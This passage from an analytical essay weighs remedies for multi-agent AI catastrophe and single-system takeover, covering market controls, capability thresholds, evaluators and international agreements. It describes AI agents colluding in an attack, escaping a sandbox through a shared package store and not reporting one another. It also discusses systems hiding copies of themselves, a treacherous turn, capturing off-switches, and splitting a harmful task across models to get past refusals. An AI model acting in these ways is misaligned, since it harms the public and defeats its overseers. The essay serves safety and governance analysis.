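The calculation assumes that every small loss is permanent and compounds with the last. If people corrected the system after every thousand decisions, the figure would never fall below 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. So the argument depends on how often people correct their systems, and Critch expects competition to make them do so less often.

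### Nearly aligned systems in large numbers

A commenter made a better argument for Critch's view by imagining two AI systems that each put a weight of 0.9 on human values and 0.1 on controlling resources. Both systems are mostly aligned, but they might compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

A catastrophe of this kind is hard to produce with two systems that care mainly about people, because neither will take a step that is ruinous by itself, but it is much easier with a thousand. Suppose each system gives human welfare a weight of 0.9 and its own control a weight of 0.1, and one action gives it 10 units of control but reduces human welfare by 1 unit. The system gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 and loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it goes ahead. If human welfare totals 1,000 units, two such systems do almost no damage, but a thousand destroy all of it. By its own standards, each system has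 then gained 1 from its own control and lost 900 from the combined harm to people.

All thousand systems would accept an agreement to stop. Testing each one alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because each does only a thousandth of the harm. This is the clearest case where many systems need a remedy that one system doesn't.

Kosoy answered that if each system is aligned with its owner, the owners can ask their systems to work out how to cooperate, and that a system has a reason to become more cooperative if it thinks there is even a small chance its rivals will do the same. Another commenter wondered why several automated executives wouldn't independently propose a deal to their boards. These are good objections to a story that takes ten years, but in the flash economy the DAOs would have to invent, agree on and enforce such a deal within about five months, while new DAOs that hadn't signed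 it kept appearing.

### Would honest advisers make governments act?

The critic Shulman argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, but his argument depends on their having honest AI advisers. If a government's AI is aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe that would kill everyone, it will warn the leaders, and they will want to live. He put annual output at over $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan, including over $20 trillion for the United States alone, and at over $14 trillion for China, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. On those figures, an agreement between the American-led group and China would cover about two-fifths of world output, and a larger share of the AI and chip industries. The two parties could make large sacrifices for safety and still stay ahead of everybody else.

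Shulman thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. He found it very hard to believe that corporate competition could do so without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments.

His case is strong against the slow production web, where governments have years to hear the warning. In the flash economy, governments have only until about the sixth month, when the DAOs are building their defended sites, to get the advice, accept it and put it into effect. The advice also has to come from systems that report bad news without being asked. In the July 2026 attack, none of OpenAI's agents is known to have told a human what the others were doing. Those agents were trying to pass a test, not advising a president, but the episode shows that capable systems don't report trouble by default.

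### What caution costs

In Christiano's savings argument, an owner who saves 95% while others save 99% on average loses just under a third of their share over 10,000-fold growth. The same calculation can show how much of their share an owner would lose through other kinds of caution.

If each fortune grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fraction of the original share that remains is

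G^(r − 1)

where G is the total growth of the economy and r is the owner's growth rate divided by the average rate. Here r is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and 10,000^(−0.04) is about 0.69. Losing half, as Christiano estimated, would take a savings rate of just under 92%.

The same holds in a race lasting months. If DAO business doubles every week for 13 weeks, it grows about 8,000-fold, and an owner who saves 95% still keeps about 70% of the original share. But the formula applies to anything that slows a company down, not only saving.

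| Careful owner's growth rate, compared with the average | Share left after 10-fold growth | After 100-fold | After 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (the savings example) | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 50% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

If a weekly board meeting lengthens a company's doubling time from seven days to eight, after 13 weeks the company has about a third of the share it would otherwise have had. If the doubling time lengthens to two weeks, the company has about 1% of that share. So Christiano is right that kindness requires little sacrifice, but his calculation doesn't show that the same is true of oversight. Critch's argument requires oversight to cut a company's growth rate by something like half, which is plausible when rivals decide in seconds but otherwise doubtful.

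A little kindness might also not be enough to keep people alive. In a later discussion, a commenter observed that an all-out race could change the climate so much that people would need huge shelters to survive. A system that cared about people only a millionth as much as about everything else might then not set aside enough resources to build them.

Critch used a story to try to explain where the advantage would come from. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a faction arises that cares only about efficiency. It makes A faster, so A begins to threaten B, and B lets a similar faction grow. No single step is big enough to make the leaders of A and B negotiate. The factions then cooperate across the border better than the cultures do, and together they take over.

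Christiano asked why ruthless automated companies would cooperate. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this is ordinary trade, which companies that care about people could also do. He gave no example of cooperation available only to ruthless companies, so this part of his case remains unproven.

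Critch and Christiano also disagreed about where an additional researcher should work. Critch argued that technology companies will always pay for alignment, because they want their products to follow instructions, and that cooperation between companies is more neglected. Christiano replied that companies may be satisfied with systems that only appear to do a good job, and that a field can't expand overnight when it is suddenly needed.

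### Rules for large numbers of agents

Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) had already promoted work on how groups of AI systems learn together and how to combine the wishes of many people. Shulman doubted that such technical work would help much. He thought well-aligned systems could do it themselves once they were clever enough, and that the harder coordination problems would come earlier, among the people building them.

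The subject has since become less abstract, because companies now sell agents that shop, negotiate and write code. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader describes a future in which most economic activity is agents trading with each other, and people neither oversee it nor benefit from it. The reader calls friendly, reliable agents "a necessary, but not sufficient piece of the puzzle", and thinks the rest is shared infrastructure, such as secure hardware and ways of settling disputes that nobody can rig.

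*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three types. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude. A remedy for one type can make another worse. For example, better communication helps agents coordinate, but it would also help them fix prices. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had trained to collaborate worked together on an attack.

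The same work cites an experiment that shows why a system made of safe parts may not be safe. Researchers paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that didn't. The strong model did the harmless but difficult parts of a task, and the weak model did the rest. Together they produced insecure code 43% of the time, compared with at most 3% for either model alone. Hammond and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents in groups as well as individually.

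The most detailed designs come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev, Franklin, Leibo et al., 2025) asks how open a market of AI agents should be to the human economy, and warns that we are on course to create, by accident, a vast market that is almost completely open. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomasev, Franklin et al., 2025) adds that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents rather than in a single model. Four of the measures these papers discuss apply directly to the flash economy.

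**Identity.** Every agent would carry an unforgeable identifier that leads to a legally responsible owner. Companies could then refuse to deal with anonymous agents. If enough had done so, they would have stopped CoinMart's ownerless DAOs in their first month. Identifiers would also speed up the search for a culprit. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. But those agents got in with other people's credentials, so an identity scheme would also need to protect against that.

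**Sandboxed markets.** Agents would trade in a separate market, perhaps with its own currency, and rules would limit what passes between it and the human economy. A cap of $10 million a day on conversions into ordinary money would not hinder a small trading agent, but it would be far too low for the free-housing project in Critch's story, which costs about $5 billion a day, 500 times the cap. The weakness is that someone can profit from every gap in these limits. Agents in OpenAI's test environment got out through its one shared store of software packages, which had been included for good reasons.

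**Circuit breakers.** Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a set limit. Prices in a flash economy may look healthy throughout, so the limit would have to be on something like the agents' share of all business. If that share is 1% on day 60 and doubles weekly, a 5% limit would trip around day 76, months before anyone builds a defended factory. DAOs have no central exchange, so the most likely places to impose a halt are payment systems and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Experience from stock markets suggests that a badly placed limit can start a rush to get out before it trips.

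Liability would make owners pay for the harm their agents do, which gives them a reason to be careful. It works poorly for very large harms. A company worth $100 million that runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage imposes an expected cost of $1 billion on others, but its own expected cost is only $1 million because it can't pay more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap but not close it. Liability also requires a court to decide who caused the harm, which is difficult if a thousand agents each contributed a thousandth of it.

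Nobody has tried the four together, and only the last two have a long record outside AI.

| Measure | Nearest real trial | What the trial leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Since 2018, EU rules have made trading firms record which algorithm is behind an order | The firms are licensed and few, and have no reason to hide |
| Sandboxed markets | Simulations such as Magentic Marketplace | No real money was at stake, and the agents had no reason to break out |
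| Circuit breakers | Stock exchanges, with mixed results | Agents may have no common exchange to halt |
| Liability | The fine on Knight Capital. New EU product-liability rules, which cover software, apply from December 2026 | Courts haven't had to divide blame among large groups of agents |

*Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes monitoring how agents interact, to find clusters that are becoming unusually capable together. Such monitoring would have been useful in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents gathered on one message board out of tens of thousands. This proposal is the newest and least tested of these ideas.

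### Holding back a single system

Market rules do little against a system that plans to seize control, because such a system will obey them until it no longer has to. Remedies for that case have to take effect while developers can still change or stop the system.

The plainest remedy is to solve alignment before building anything more powerful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* they set out the best argument against waiting, which is that alignment research may depend on having advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers. Results from weak models often don't carry over to strong ones, and OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research. That is a reason to spend more of the available time and computing power on safety at each level of capability, not to hurry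 to the next. OpenAI's record on this is not encouraging, since it disbanded the team behind the automated researcher in 2024 and, according to press reports, never gave it the computing power it had promised.

With *capability thresholds*, a developer states in advance what it will do once a system can do some dangerous thing. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI defined a critical level of AI self-improvement as either a system that outperforms human research scientists or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

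By the time the measure of pace clearly shows that the threshold has been crossed, three months at five times the old speed will have produced 15 months of progress. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Competition can therefore weaken the remedy for a single dangerous system, just as it weakens oversight in Critch's companies.

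A more direct approach would limit the pace of automated AI research. Ord's point about generation time, the time it takes to build and test each new system, suggests requiring a minimum interval between generations. If every generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, and regulators require at least three months of testing between generations, capability grows at most about fivefold in a year. With one month between generations, it grows about 130-fold. Regulators wouldn't need to measure intelligence or detect hidden aims to apply this rule, but someone would have to define what counts as a new generation, and a developer could avoid the rule by making many small updates.

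### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

Of these remedies, embedded evaluators have made the most progress. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed itself to them without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises after the July attack, but they arrived six weeks late. In June, an alert had led staff to the agents, and the on-call team had let the test continue. Evaluators already working there might have understood the message board then.

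AI companies have not agreed on a pace of development. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. OpenAI has paused training more than once, but in response to its own incidents. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These promises concern how carefully the companies work and do not address the pace of development.

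Cooperation between countries has so far produced a channel for talking. Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a way to notify each other of incidents, with another exchange due by November. An international inspectorate is an older and more ambitious idea. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported them (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

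Whether countries will go further depends on what they think they gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people who favour a race see it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The first column of numbers below is theirs, and only their order matters. The second adds an illustrative assumption that any race lowers both countries' outcomes by 1.5 units by making a catastrophe more likely.

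| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | With a shared risk from any race |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the other races | 0 | −1.5 |

In the second column, a country does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races, so the dilemma becomes a question of whether each trusts the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that anyone is certain to, and argue that a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. Embedded evaluators are therefore more valuable than they look, because they could give each side a reason to believe that the other is holding back. They would help only if each government trusted the evaluators working in the other's companies, and nobody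 has arranged that.

### Where the remedies conflict

The remedies for the two risks conflict most sharply over open release. A developer that publishes its best system cuts the diffusion lag almost to nothing, so no one gets far enough ahead to take over. But CoinMart did this on day 1, which is why nobody could later recall the software. A single central project has the opposite effect. Without competitors, it has no commercial reason to skip its checks, and there aren't many DAOs to govern. But if its system is misaligned, there is no other system of similar strength to stop it.

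A central project is dangerous even if its system is aligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that whoever controls such a system could use it to dominate everyone else, and that rival countries could go to war to prevent that.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive several superintelligent systems under human control if there were only a handful, each belonging to a government. If each holder of such a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with a thousand. Even with five, the risk reaches about 22% over 50 years, so this arrangement is only a temporary solution.

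Martin compares three plans for governments: gaining a strategic advantage over rivals, developing AI cooperatively, and a global moratorium. He thinks all three have enormous downsides, so a massive risk isn't enough to rule a plan out. Cooperation might be too weak if advanced AI favours attackers over defenders. A failed moratorium could give the lead to the most reckless developer and waste the chance to build AI that protects people.

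| Measure | Takeover by one system | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best systems | Less likely | More likely |
| One central project | More likely | Less likely |
| A pause by the leading developer alone | Less likely from that developer, but others catch up | More likely, if it leaves many equals |
| A central off-switch for all agents | A prize for any system that captures it | Less likely |
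| Many different models instead of one | More developers who must each get alignment right | Fewer failures that happen all at once |

Off-switches can make a takeover by one system easier, a risk that deserves more attention than it usually gets. Registers of agents, payment controls and circuit breakers all work by giving some body power over every agent at once, and that power would be most useful to a misaligned system. A market regulator that used a single AI system to run these controls to prevent a flash economy would build much of what a singleton needs. Splitting the controls between several bodies, with people holding some of the keys, would reduce this danger but slow decisions.

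### What would help with both

Some measures avoid the trade-off because both kinds of catastrophe pass through a stage where the systems need the same things, such as computing power. Critch's DAOs buy it from human companies, and Sable, the system in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, uses it to run hidden copies of itself. If cloud companies had to identify their large customers and be able to cut them off within minutes, people could act against either. The requirement would not work against a system that had already built its own chips, and in both stories people lose control before that happens.

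Longer intervals between generations of AI also help with both dangers. They limit how far a secret project can get ahead, and they give companies and regulators time to see how large numbers of the current agents behave together before the next generation arrives. To do both, the intervals have to bind every leading developer, which requires the kind of agreement that Amodei's second and third steps call for.

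Honesty towards owners would help more than almost any rule about markets. Shulman's whole argument depends on it, and a single system that reliably told its developers about its plans couldn't make a treacherous turn. Developers could test for part of this honesty by placing agents in groups, letting some misbehave, and counting how often the others tell a human. As with other tests, agents that recognise the test might report more often than they would in real use.

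The least technical measure is to stay able to live without the systems. In the earlier example, storing 60 days of food instead of 30 would double the share that AI-run farms could safely grow, from a sixth to a third. This works whoever runs the farms and whatever their aims, and no AI company has to agree to it. But governments would have to pay for the stores every year, even when the farms run perfectly.
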